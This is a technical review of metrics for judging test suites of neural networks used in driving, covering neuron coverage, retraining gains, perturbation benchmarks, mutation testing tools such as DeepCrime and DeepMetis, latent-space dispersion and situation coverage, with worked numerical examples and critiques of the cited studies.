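Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, started with 25 classifiers of handwritten digits or small photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each, which gave them 100 models. They compared coverage with the Lipschitz constant and CLEVER using Kendall's rank correlation,

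τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs.

Neuron coverage had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29 with CLEVER, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak correlation between strong activation coverage and CLEVER on the photographs.

Dong and colleagues measured every model's coverage on the same standard test images, so their result is limited evidence about test suites. It counts against the idea that a model is robust if its test images activate many neurons, but it can't show which of two suites would find more faults in one model.

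Their second comparison comes closer because the suites differ, but the models and attacks differ too. For each retrained model, they compared the change in robustness with the change in coverage after adding the adversarial images to the test set. They found no correlation, except a negative one for top-k coverage on the photographs. The direction of some correlations depended on the network family.

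*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* reports a replication that better isolates the contribution of coverage. It divided generated images into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, then retrained models on each group. The resulting models did not differ significantly in quality.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a perception model. They set aside 5,000 images, altered them and recorded a bug if

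mAP(altered image) / mAP(original image) ≤ α,

where mAP is the mean average precision and α is a limit they chose. In other runs, an altered image also had to raise coverage before it counted as a bug. They then retrained the detector on the bugs. Retraining improved its precision by between 26% and 64% on average, in relative terms, depending on the type of robustness, but they found no evidence that the coverage condition helped. For a tester who wants to collect useful training images, this is a more direct result than a correlation across 100 classifiers.

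### Judging tests by what retraining repairs

Because engineers repair a network by retraining it, Wang and colleagues judge a set of tests T by the improvement afterwards, which can be written as

G(T) = R(f_T) − R(f),

where f is the original model, f_T is the model retrained on its old data plus T, and R is a robustness score. Their R is accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half from the one-step attack FGSM and half from the stronger PGD.

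To predict which tests will help, they compute

FOL(x) = ε · ‖∇L(x)‖₂,

the first-order loss. It is near zero when the loss L has levelled off around the altered image x, which suggests that the attack has found about the worst change nearby. Their generator looks for images with either very low or very high values.

They ran it against ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, for 20 minutes on each of four image datasets. ADAPT produced more failing images, 17,864 on average compared with 13,667. But after retraining, average robustness was 34.2% with ADAPT's images and 51.1% with theirs, so ranking the two sets of tests by number of failures would have put the less helpful set first.

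But the gain depends heavily on R. When Wang and colleagues retrained models on images from FGSM and PGD and then tested them on images from three coverage-guided tools, robustness fell noticeably. The digit classifiers still got 72% to 80% of the images right, averaged over three ways of selecting the training images, while the photograph classifiers got 14% to 19% right.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* restricted a coverage-guided tool, which can normally rotate and blur images, to adjusting pixel values as FGSM and PGD do. Retraining on gradient attacks such as PGD still didn't repair the failures the tool found, and retraining on the tool's images didn't repair the failures from gradient attacks. Rotation and blur therefore don't fully explain why the two methods find different failures.

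A large gain may therefore only mean that the suite resembles the images used to compute R. A suite of foggy frames could score high if R is accuracy in fog but close to zero if R is accuracy in glare. Guo and colleagues also describe work by Yuan and colleagues in which fine-tuning on generated failures made models less robust, because the images trained them in conflicting directions. Such a suite would have a negative score, even if every failure in it was real.

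The measure also conflates finding a fault with supplying the data to fix it. A suite might reveal that a network is too small to recognise distant cyclists, which more images of cyclists wouldn't fix. Training on images that the model already handles can also improve it, even though those images reveal no faults.

### Thirty-two perturbations and two driving tasks

A third approach is to count how many types of perturbation expose a failure. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) provide the most extensive data for driving in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their search returned 2,943 papers. They worked down a ranked list until ten in a row added nothing new, and found 38 types in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes, drawn patterns, colour changes and images remade by generative models.

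They dropped five types that often make driving images invalid, including rotation and reflection. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame when the simulators allowed 33.3, and the delay alone could have made the car crash. For each of the remaining 32 types, they raised the strength until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point and divided the range into five levels.

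They tested two systems. The first, a segmentation network called SegFormer, processed rendered street images. Its score was the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The second system was a version of DAVE-2 that also controls speed. It drove ten roads at each of the five levels, in the Udacity simulator and in a simulator for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled vehicle. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

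| Perturbation | SegFormer, mean IoU | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 52% | 74% |
| Higher saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
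| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Noise harmed segmentation the most relative to driving. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels, cut the segmentation score by 38% but hardly affected the driving. Snow, histogram equalisation (which spreads out the brightness values) and higher saturation harmed driving much more than segmentation. Fourteen perturbations, counting higher and lower saturation separately, left the mean IoU within 0.02 of its clean value, but nine of those caused failures in more than 30% of runs in at least one simulator. A tester who chose perturbations by their effect on segmentation would have discarded some of the most damaging ones for driving.

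The two levels are hard to compare directly, though, because Lambertenghi and colleagues used a different model and a different task at each. SegFormer might have driven well in snow, and DAVE-2's steering predictions might have been poor on noisy frames. Noise may also matter less in closed-loop driving, since errors in random directions partly cancel out, while a shifted image pushes the car the same way in every frame. With shifted images, DAVE-2 had a 20% success rate in Udacity, the lowest in the study.

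Results also differed between simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how each one models the car's movement, but they trained a separate DAVE-2 for each simulator, so differences between the networks may also have contributed.

The number of perturbation types that cause at least one failure has little room to vary as a measure of a test suite. Of the 32 types, 30 caused a failure in Udacity and 26 did in Donkey Car. Only zigzag lines caused none in either. A type that caused one failure in 50 runs counts as much as shifting the image, which caused 40. Four kinds of blur are counted separately even if they expose the same dependence on sharp lane markings. The count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. All 27 failures with higher saturation in Donkey Car were timeouts, so the car was too slow but never left the road.

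### From artificial perturbations to simulated weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained both systems on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. Unlike the repairs that failed to carry over between attacks, these gains appeared in conditions the training images only roughly imitated. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. The variety of the perturbations may explain the gains, though they did include artificial fog and snow.

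Retraining also gave both systems scenes or roads they hadn't seen before. In clear weather, DAVE-2's success rate on the test roads rose from 64% to 78%, so part of the improvement may have come from the new roads and not from the perturbations. Retraining on the same roads without perturbations would have separated the two effects. The steering also became less smooth in clear weather, with the jitter score rising from 2.32% to 5.20%.

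The largest reported gain is from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The other success rates fit a total of 14 roads, although the paper describes 15, and seven failures on 14 roads would make the starting rate 50%.

### PerturbationDrive

The benchmark uses a library called PerturbationDrive. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an extended version that also works with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The extended version adds moving effects, such as raindrops that slide down the lens over successive frames. It can also perturb only the pixels that a method called GradCAM identifies as most important to the network's output.

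In its simpler closed-loop mode, the tool raises the strength of each perturbation until the car fails, then moves on to the next. It thus finds the lowest strength at which each perturbation caused a failure. This is more informative than a count of failures, because a model that leaves the lane in light haze has a more urgent problem than one that fails only when a person can barely see the road.

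The other mode uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations of road shape, perturbation type and strength that make the car fail. The algorithm needs the perturbation types in a meaningful order, so Leonhard and colleagues ranked them by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving in 2,450 simulated scenarios. They report no failures found with the search. The ranking may not suit other models, and even for DAVE-2, contrast changes were among the milder perturbations in Udacity but among the worst in Donkey Car.

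## Planting known faults to see whether a suite finds them

Because nobody has a list of a model's real faults, mutation testing uses faults that testers choose. They make copies of the model, plant a fault in each and count how many of these faulty copies, or mutants, the suite can distinguish from the original.

The method comes from ordinary software. Suppose a program sounds a warning when the car's speed is above 50 km/h, and a mutation tool changes "above 50" to "50 or above". Tests at 30 and 80 km/h give the same result on both versions. A test at exactly 50 gives different results, so it kills the mutant. The mutation score is

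MS = killed mutants / all mutants.

Testers first run the suite on the original program and keep only the tests it passes, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues explain in *DeepMutation* (2018). If the suite misses a mutant, which is a copy of the program with a planted fault, that fault suggests what test to add, such as one at the speed limit. Neuron coverage doesn't suggest which test to add, because an inactive neuron doesn't correspond to any particular mistake.

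### Five mutants of a steering model

In this invented example, a tester trains 20 copies of a steering model in the original way and 20 more with each of five changes. The tester uses the two suites from the first section. One has 1,000 frames of straight motorway at noon, and the other has a mix of 1,000 frames, 300 of which show low sun or a tight left bend. The table gives the average RMSE for each set of 20 copies. Within each set, the standard deviation of the RMSE is 0.004 on the motorway suite and 0.006 on the mixed suite.

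| Change | Motorway suite | Mixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| No low-sun frames in training | 0.041 | 0.102 |
| Left bends labelled "straight ahead" | 0.039 | 0.121 |
| Learning rate ten times too low | 0.052 | 0.097 |
| Training stopped after two passes | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Training frames in another order | 0.041 | 0.081 |

The motorway suite kills two of the five mutants, a score of 40%, and the mixed suite kills four, a score of 80%. Here the score ranks the suites correctly, and the surviving mutants show what the motorway suite lacks.

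Neither suite kills the last mutant. If the training program shuffles the frames anyway, changing their order isn't a fault, and no suite could detect the change. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and try to exclude it from the score. Excluding this one would raise the two scores to 50% and 100%.

### Two clean copies already differ

The tester trains 20 copies because training usually starts from random parameters, so two clean copies of the same model make slightly different errors. If the tester trained only one copy of each version and counted a kill whenever the mutant had the larger error, a mutant that changes nothing on a suite would count as killed about half the time. On average, the motorway suite would score about 70% and the mixed suite about 90%. Both scores would be too high, and the gap between the suites would shrink from 40 points to 20.

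Ma and colleagues start from an even looser rule, under which a suite kills a mutant if the mutant gets at least one input wrong that the original got right. Suppose a clean copy does this on 0.1% of frames, independently. A suite of 1,000 frames would then "kill" the clean copy with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and a suite of 5,000 frames would do so 99% of the time.

Ma and colleagues recognised that large suites kill mutants too easily and proposed a stricter score for classifiers:

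MS = Σ (classes killed in each mutant) / (number of mutants · number of classes).

A suite kills a class if it contains at least one image of that class that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant misclassifies. An error margin has been suggested for models that output a number, but a tester of a steering model would also have to divide the angles into ranges to serve as classes. With 25 ranges of 200 frames each, the clean copy would still fail in about 18% of the ranges.

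DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella presented in 2021, uses a statistical definition from earlier work by Jahangirova and Tonella. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the original and the mutant several times each, by default 20.
2. Run the suite on every copy and record its accuracy or average error.
3. Test whether the two sets of 20 results differ by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05).
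4. Measure the size of the difference and count a kill only if it is also large enough to matter.

One common measure of size is Cohen's d,

d = (mean of mutants − mean of originals) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the copies. For the mutant without low-sun frames, d is 0.25 on the motorway suite and 3.7 on the mixed suite. In their own experiments, Riccio and colleagues required at least 0.5. With 20 copies, this adds little to the significance test, since a standard t-test already needs a d of about 0.64. With 200 copies, a d of 0.2 would be significant, and the size requirement would start to matter.

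This definition removes most accidental kills, but it compares averages over the whole suite, so it can miss a fault that affects few frames. Suppose a mutant's steering error is 2 degrees larger in low sun and otherwise unchanged. Its average error rises by 0.3 degrees on a suite where 15% of frames show low sun, but by only 0.01 degrees on one where 0.5% do. If clean copies vary by 0.1 degrees, the first suite kills the mutant and the second almost certainly doesn't, even though both contain frames that expose the fault.

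Adding tests can therefore lower the score. In one of Riccio and colleagues' experiments, on a model that predicts where an eye is looking, adding generated images lowered the average score for noisy training data from 25% to 15%. A tester of a driving model could compare errors separately for each condition, but each extra comparison adds another chance of an accidental kill.

### How much damage a suite can detect

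Planted faults vary in severity. Deleting 99% of the training data would ruin almost any model, while deleting 0.1% might change nothing. DeepCrime therefore searches for the smallest amount of damage that a suite detects. It starts by deleting 99% of the data. If the suite detects that fault, DeepCrime tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the remaining range until it is small enough.

It runs the same search with the training data in place of the test suite, on the assumption that a model is most sensitive to the data it learned from. For one type of fault, the score is

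MS = range killed by both / range killed by the training data.

Riccio and colleagues give an example in which the training data kill every mutant with at least 10% of the data deleted, while the suite kills only those with at least 25% deleted. The suite's score for this fault type is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10) = 0.83. Its overall score is the average over all fault types.

The training data also determine which mutants count, because DeepCrime treats a mutant as probably equivalent to the original model if even the training data don't kill it. If the training drives include no snow, a mutant that differs from the original only on snowy roads would be excluded as equivalent, and a suite without snow could still score 100%. The score measures how well a suite detects damage to what the model has learned, so it can't show that the model never learned to drive in snow.

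### Before training or after

DeepMutation, one of the first mutation tools for neural networks, can plant faults before or after training. Eight of its operators (rules for making mutants) change the training data or the training program. They duplicate, delete, reorder, mislabel or add noise to data, or they change the network's layers. Eight more change an already trained network, so they need no retraining. Ma and colleagues say they did not design the operators to simulate human mistakes directly.

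DeepCrime is designed to simulate real faults that developers reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub or described in interviews. It derives 35 mutation operators from these faults and implements 24, all of which act before training. They can damage the training data, lower the learning rate, cut the number of training passes, remove an activation function or set the wrong loss function.

The drawback is training time. If a steering model takes an hour to train, training 20 copies of each of 100 mutants takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days on one machine. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a figure of more than 123 hours for running DeepCrime on one small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

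In 2025, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues introduced MuFF, which again changes trained models. It has only two operators, which weaken the effect of weights or neurons, and it automatically checks that the resulting mutants are stable. According to Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, MuFF generates mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Its score responds slightly less than DeepCrime's to changes in the quality of the test set. All three of DeepCrime's designers also worked on MuFF, so they had little reason to make DeepCrime look bad.

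Speed doesn't help if the mutants are unlike real faults. Developers sometimes delete the wrong folder of recordings or choose a bad learning rate, but nobody weakens a single neuron by mistake. A mutant with a weakened neuron could still behave like a real fault, and researchers can measure whether it does.

DeepMutation's "local" operators, which damage only one kind of data, may be the most useful for driving. A tester could delete all the low-sun frames, or mislabel only the left bends, as in the invented example. Deleting frames at random removes a little of every condition, and because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, this may barely affect the model.

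### Writing tests to kill mutants

Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis to generate tests that kill surviving mutants. They tried it on a digit classifier and on the gaze model, which, like a steering model, takes an image and outputs angles. A rendering program draws each eye from a list of settings, so the correct answer is known. They counted a prediction as wrong if it was more than 5 degrees off.

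DeepMetis keeps a population of inputs, alters them at random and favours those on which the mutant is close to failing. For the gaze model, it tries to minimise

f(x) = Σ (tolerance − error of copy m on input x),

summed over several trained copies of the mutant. (Once a copy's error exceeds the tolerance, its term becomes negative.) It also favours inputs unlike those it has already found, and an input must still give the right answer on the original model.

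For the gaze model, the search raised the average score more when it used more copies of each mutant. The score rose from 29% to 40% with one copy and to 68% with five. With one copy, the search probably finds inputs that depend on that copy's quirks. For digits, the score rose from 2% to 89% with five copies.

These gains start from deliberately weakened suites. The standard digit test set already scored 100%, and the gaze test set scored 92.5%, so Riccio and colleagues removed the inputs most likely to distinguish mutants, leaving 4,813 digits and 4,000 eye images. It is itself a problem that an ordinary test set can score 100%, because a better set could not score higher.

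They then checked whether the tests also catch faults that the search had not targeted. They held out one mutant, added the tests generated for mutants of other types, and checked whether the enlarged suite killed the held-out mutant. It did in 82% of runs overall, or about 90% for digits and 71% for gaze. The weakest result for gaze, which is also the most relevant to driving, came when the held-out fault was missing training data. The suite killed that mutant in only one run out of ten.

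The check doesn't control for the size of the suite. The added tests more than doubled the gaze model's suite, and Riccio and colleagues didn't report how well the suite would have done if they had added the same number of ordinary eye images instead. The held-out faults were also DeepCrime mutants, so the result doesn't show that the tests would catch a real fault.

DLFuzz, a tool guided by neuron coverage, did almost as well as DeepMetis on digits, with an average score of 85%, but it needed 91 inputs per mutant, compared with 19 for DeepMetis. The difference in score was statistically significant for only two of the twelve mutants, so the main advantage of DeepMetis here is that people have fewer images to label.

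Riccio and colleagues also report that Jahangirova and Tonella found the mutation score better than neuron or surprise coverage at separating weak test sets from strong ones. The weak sets again came from removing inputs on which the classifier was unsure, so this result shows that the mutation score responds to the loss of difficult inputs, which may not be the ones that expose real faults.

### The argument from mutants to real faults

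A tester who relies on the mutation score is making roughly this argument:

1. A mutation tool can plant faults that behave like real ones.
2. Tests that expose the planted faults therefore tend to expose real faults too.
3. So a suite that kills more mutants will reveal more of the real faults.

The second step is a version of the coupling effect, the 1978 proposal by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch complex ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite good evidence for it in ordinary software. For instance, Just and colleagues found in 2014 that the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults in several Java projects.

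To examine the first two steps for neural networks, Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 reproducible faults from four public datasets. Of these, 19 were dirty training data and 67 were mistakes in the training program. Each fault came with a corrected version, or the researchers built one by cleaning the data. They made mutants from the corrected version and compared them with the real fault. They used DeepCrime to plant faults before training and DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation, to change trained models.

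They trained each version five times and computed a killing probability for every test input. This is the share of the five copies that get the input wrong when the matching clean copy gets it right. Suppose four images have these killing probabilities:

| Image | Mutant | Real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault:

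CS = Σ min(mutant, fault) / Σ mutant = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

Behavioural similarity also counts the inputs that expose the real fault but don't kill the mutant:

IoU = Σ min(mutant, fault) / Σ max(mutant, fault) = 1.2 / 2.8 = 0.43.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to DeepCrime, which inflates these counts, but DeepCrime also did better in significance tests that don't depend on the tie-breaking rule. Most of its operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. But their median similarity was about 0.15 to 0.25, so a typical mutant fails on rather different inputs from the real fault.

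The coupling figures are hard to interpret without a baseline for chance. If a real fault makes the model fail on 60% of inputs, a mutant that fails on inputs chosen at random will have a coupling strength of about 0.6. Some mistakes in a training program cause failures this often, so part of the coupling may come from the severity of the faults.

Severity could also explain some of DeepCrime's lead in similarity. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that lose too much accuracy, and Ahmed and colleagues left its threshold at 0.9. A mutant that fails on a tenth of the inputs can have a similarity of at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 with a fault that causes failures on half of them. Comparing the tools on mild real faults would be fairer, and such faults are also more likely to go undetected in ordinary testing and reach the road.

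Both kinds of mutant resembled data faults (missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistencies) less than program faults, and their similarity to data faults stayed below 0.4. This weakens the evidence for driving, because steering models may well suffer more from gaps in their recordings than from a wrong activation function. Ahmed and colleagues also studied only classifiers, excluding regression models such as DAVE-2, which output a number.

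The third step, from mutants to suites, is unresolved. The study compares results for individual inputs on mutants and on real faults. It doesn't build many suites of equal size and check whether those with higher mutation scores reveal more real faults, as Chen and colleagues did for coverage and errors.

### Choosing which mutants to keep

A mutant that every suite kills is no help in comparing suites, and a mutant that resembles no real fault may reward the wrong tests. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues score mutants on both qualities. Realism is the similarity measure above. Resistance is

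R = (1 − S) · (1 − C),

where S is the mutant's average killing probability over all test inputs, and C measures how easily the inputs that kill it also kill mutants in general. If S is 0.1 and C is 0.3, resistance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Most operators produced mutants with a resistance between about 0.5 and 0.75.

How hard a mutant was to kill turned out to be largely unrelated to how realistic it was. In one dataset, about a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both measures, about a quarter were below it on both, and the rest were split evenly between the two mixed cases, much as chance would produce.

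Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues grouped similar operator settings into families and kept a family if at least 25% of its mutants were high in both resistance and realism. They chose the families on three of the datasets and tested the choice on the fourth. The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while median resistance and realism hardly changed.

Deleting mutants at random would also have left the medians about the same. The better evidence for the method is a modest rise in the share of mutants high on both qualities, from 22.1% to 26.6%, although the number of such mutants fell from about 1,090 to 580. For a steering model, the cut would shorten training from 83 days to about 37, which is still a long time.

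### Using mutants to set the oracle

A mutation score depends on the oracle as well as on the inputs. Suppose a tester runs 20 mutants of a steering model on the same simulated roads. Clean copies of the model never stray more than 0.7 metres from the centre of the lane. Four mutants stray more than 1.5 metres, and another eight stray between 0.8 and 1.5 metres. With the 1.5-metre limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used, the suite kills 4 of the 20 mutants and scores 20%. With a limit of 0.8 metres, the same suite kills 12 and scores 60%, and the clean copies still raise no false alarms.

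Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella used this dependence in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), the source of the oracle with 26 measures of driving quality. Riccio and colleagues cite it as an example of using mutants to calculate the best oracles for autonomous vehicles. The pass-or-fail rule is judged by whether it flags many mutants and few clean models. Using several measures can help because a mutant may steer jerkily without ever straying far from the centre of the lane.

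An oracle tuned in this way detects departures from how the clean model drives, which aren't always dangerous. A car 0.8 metres from the centre of a wide lane may be safe. If the clean model drives badly in some way, such as cutting left bends, the tuned limits will allow mutants to do the same. Testers who use mutants to choose the limits should use different mutants to score the suite, or the score will be too high.

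### A substitute that needs no mutants

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose a measure that avoids the cost of training mutants. It uses the network's internal response to each image, taken from its last fully connected layer. For each class, such as one type of traffic sign, they average the responses to the training images to find a centre. They then compute

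LSCDᵢ = average distance of the test images of class i from the centre of class i,

and average the result over all classes. A high value means that the test images lie far from what the network has learned. If two stop signs lie at distances 2 and 4 from their centre and two speed signs at 1 and 3 from theirs, the class values are 3 and 2, and the dispersion is 2.5.

The evaluation of dispersion used handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs, with both the standard test images and altered images that the networks misclassified. For traffic signs, dispersion was 55.71 on the standard images and about 187 to 189 on the altered ones. Across 129 mutants, dispersion had an average correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. It was also about 36 times faster to compute than surprise coverage.

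Plain accuracy did better than dispersion, with a correlation of −0.95. Both measures require the correct label of every test image, so using dispersion doesn't reduce the labelling work. The strong correlation for accuracy isn't surprising, because Vekariya and colleagues define a mutant's mutation score as the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the original. The original traffic-sign network was right on 99.71% of the standard images, so on that set, disagreeing with it is almost the same as being wrong. This score also uses a single trained copy of each mutant, so it includes some of the random variation that DeepCrime's definition filters out.

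The correlations are computed across mutant networks, not across many different suites for one network. They mainly show that networks whose outputs differ more from the original's also have more widely scattered responses. The reported p-values also can't all be right, because a correlation of 0.020 over 42 mutants is listed with a p-value of 0.00 when it should be around 0.9.

Because the measure is an average, a tester can also raise it simply by deleting images near the class centres, even though the smaller suite tests nothing new. A suite of near-identical, badly distorted signs could score higher than one that covers many signs in ordinary and difficult conditions.

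Dispersion could apply to a traffic-sign classifier, but not directly to a steering model, because steering angles have no classes and therefore no class centres. A tester could divide the angles into ranges and treat each range as a class, but "straight ahead" would then include motorways, village streets and car parks. Frames from these places may lie far from any common centre even when the model steers correctly on all of them. Measuring the distance to the nearest training frames would avoid this problem, but that measure would be similar to surprise, which already works for steering models.

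## Coverage and diversity of driving situations

A test suite without fog can't reveal a fault that appears only in fog. Situation coverage applies this reasoning to the whole driving situation, including the weather, the type of road, and the other road users and how they move. Testers can usually measure it without looking inside the network, so the score need not change when engineers retrain the model. A gap in situation coverage is also easier to act on than an inactive neuron, because testers can record or simulate the missing condition. But a suite that includes fog may still miss the fault, and testers have to decide which conditions to count.

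### Counting conditions singly and in pairs

Suppose an operational design domain has three kinds of weather (clear, rain and fog), three kinds of road (motorway, town street and country road) and two kinds of other road user (car and cyclist). That makes eight single values, 21 pairs and 18 full combinations. Cyclists are not allowed on the motorway, so 20 pairs and 15 full combinations remain.

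Three tests are enough to cover all eight single values: a car on a clear motorway, a cyclist on a rainy town street and a car on a foggy country road. Covering every pair of values takes nine tests, because there are nine pairs of weather and road and each test covers only one of them. Each cell below shows the road user in one of the nine tests.

| | Motorway | Town street | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|
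| Clear | Car | Cyclist | Car |
| Rain | Car | Car | Cyclist |
| Fog | Car | Cyclist | Car |

The two suites score as follows.

| What the tester counts | Three tests | Nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Pairs | 9 of 20 (45%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Full combinations | 3 of 15 (20%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

Even the nine-test suite has no cyclist on a foggy country road, so it would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) point out in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that in practice, testers mostly count single factors, or combinations of two or three at most.

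Even when there are many attributes, a few scenarios can cover every pair of attribute values. If each of the 32 attributes in Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios had two values, there would be 4.3 billion combinations but only 1,984 pairs. Each scenario contains 496 of those pairs, and eight well-chosen scenarios can cover them all. Few engineers would trust a car after only eight tests, even if those tests achieved full pair coverage.

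One cell of the grid can also contain very different events. For example, a cyclist riding steadily 50 metres ahead and a cyclist swerving round a parked van 5 metres ahead would both fill the cell for cyclists on rainy town streets. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) makes the same point about scenario coverage in general, noting that many situations can occur within one scenario.

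Researchers have seldom checked whether filling the grid finds more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes several earlier proposals that were made without properly evaluating how well they find faults. In the paper's own experiment, researchers planted faults in a simple simulated car and compared tests generated for situation coverage with random tests. The two methods performed about the same, with a very slight advantage for coverage. The researchers concluded that coverage probably has no significant benefit for such simple software, but they expected it to help with more mature systems.

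That expectation is reasonable, because random tests quickly find faults that show up often. If a fault appears in 20% of situations, 20 random tests have about a 99% chance of revealing it. If it appears in only one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, 1,000 random tests will miss it 37% of the time, while a suite with one test per combination will include that combination. However, the experiment didn't test this case.

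Speeds and distances don't divide naturally into cells. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu et al., 2023) presents GUARD, which treats the scenario space as continuous. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates results between tested points and the uncertainty of those estimates, and splits the space at a probability threshold. If the car responds safely when another vehicle cuts in at both 20 and 30 metres ahead, the model will usually predict a safe response at 25 metres too. Interpolating this way is sensible for braking distances but riskier for a neural network, which may fail on an isolated input between two that it handles well.

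### A map drawn from test results

Neelofar and Aleti let the test results decide which conditions matter. Their two-dimensional map takes four steps to build.

1. Describe each scenario by features such as speed, distance, throttle or the number of right turns.
2. Group similar features and take one from each group. Keep the combination that best predicts whether a scenario fails.
3. Give each scenario two coordinates from which linear formulas can recover its features and its outcome as closely as possible.
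4. Draw outlines around the dense groups of points and add up the areas. Isolated points don't count.

The third step chooses the matrices A, B and C that minimise

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF.

F holds the features, Y the outcomes and Z the coordinates on the map. The first term keeps scenarios with similar features close together, and the second separates failures from passes.

Neelofar and Aleti compute three measures from the map. One is the area occupied by all the tests, and another is the area where failing tests outnumber passing ones. The third is

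coverage = 100 · (area of all tests) / (area inside the boundary).

To find the boundary, Neelofar and Aleti combine the highest and lowest value of each feature, discard combinations that are unlikely given the correlations between features, and place the rest on the map. Because the extreme values come from the test suite, a suite with speeds up to 50 km/h could have high coverage even if the car is meant to drive at 100 km/h. They acknowledge this and suggest taking the limits from the operational design domain instead.

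They tested the measures on scenarios from two earlier projects.

| | Apollo | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Simulated San Francisco | Generated bends and straights |
| Failure | Collision or unsafe distance | Leaving the lane |
| Scenarios | 28,964 | 5,639 |
| Failing scenarios | 12,932 (45%) | 2,541 (45%) |

Apollo is a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, two at each failure rate from 5% to 75% in steps of five percentage points. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the number of failures and each of their three measures and four older ones.

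| Measure | Correlation with the number of failures |
|---|---|
| Area of failing tests | Very high and significant in both sets |
| Area of all tests | Very low in both sets |
| Coverage | Moderate, not significant |
| Average distance between scenarios | Moderate to high, not always significant |
| Evenness of feature values (Shannon index) | Strongly positive for Apollo, negative for lane keeping |
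| Compression distance | None, or not significant |
| Standard deviation | None, or not significant |

Compression distance measures how little space a computer saves by compressing the scenarios together, which is an awkward way to compare lists of speeds and angles. It was also by far the slowest to compute, whereas the map and its measures took under 50 seconds for 10,000 scenarios.

The "moderate" correlation for coverage was presumably below about 0.36, since with 30 samples any higher correlation is significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues would call a correlation that low weak. Coverage is the area of all tests divided by the area inside the boundary, so the two measures would have ranked the samples identically if the boundary were fixed. Their different correlations suggest that the boundary moved from sample to sample.

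### Can the area of failures show what a suite missed?

Of the seven measures, only the area of failing tests tracked failures reliably, but a tester can compute it only after finding the failures. A suite that finds none has an area of zero, whether the car drives well or the suite tests it only on empty motorways. The area also cannot reveal a kind of failure that no test triggered. A tester who only wants to know the number of failures can count them more easily than compute the area.

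The experiment also favours this measure. A region counts only if failures outnumber passes there, and the researchers set the overall share of failures. If a region holds 10% of all failing scenarios and 5% of all passing ones, a sample with 5% failures would have about 12 failing and 119 passing scenarios there, so the region wouldn't count. A sample with 75% failures would have about 188 failing and 31 passing scenarios there, so the region would count. The area therefore grows with the share of failures, even when the failures are spread over the map in the same way.

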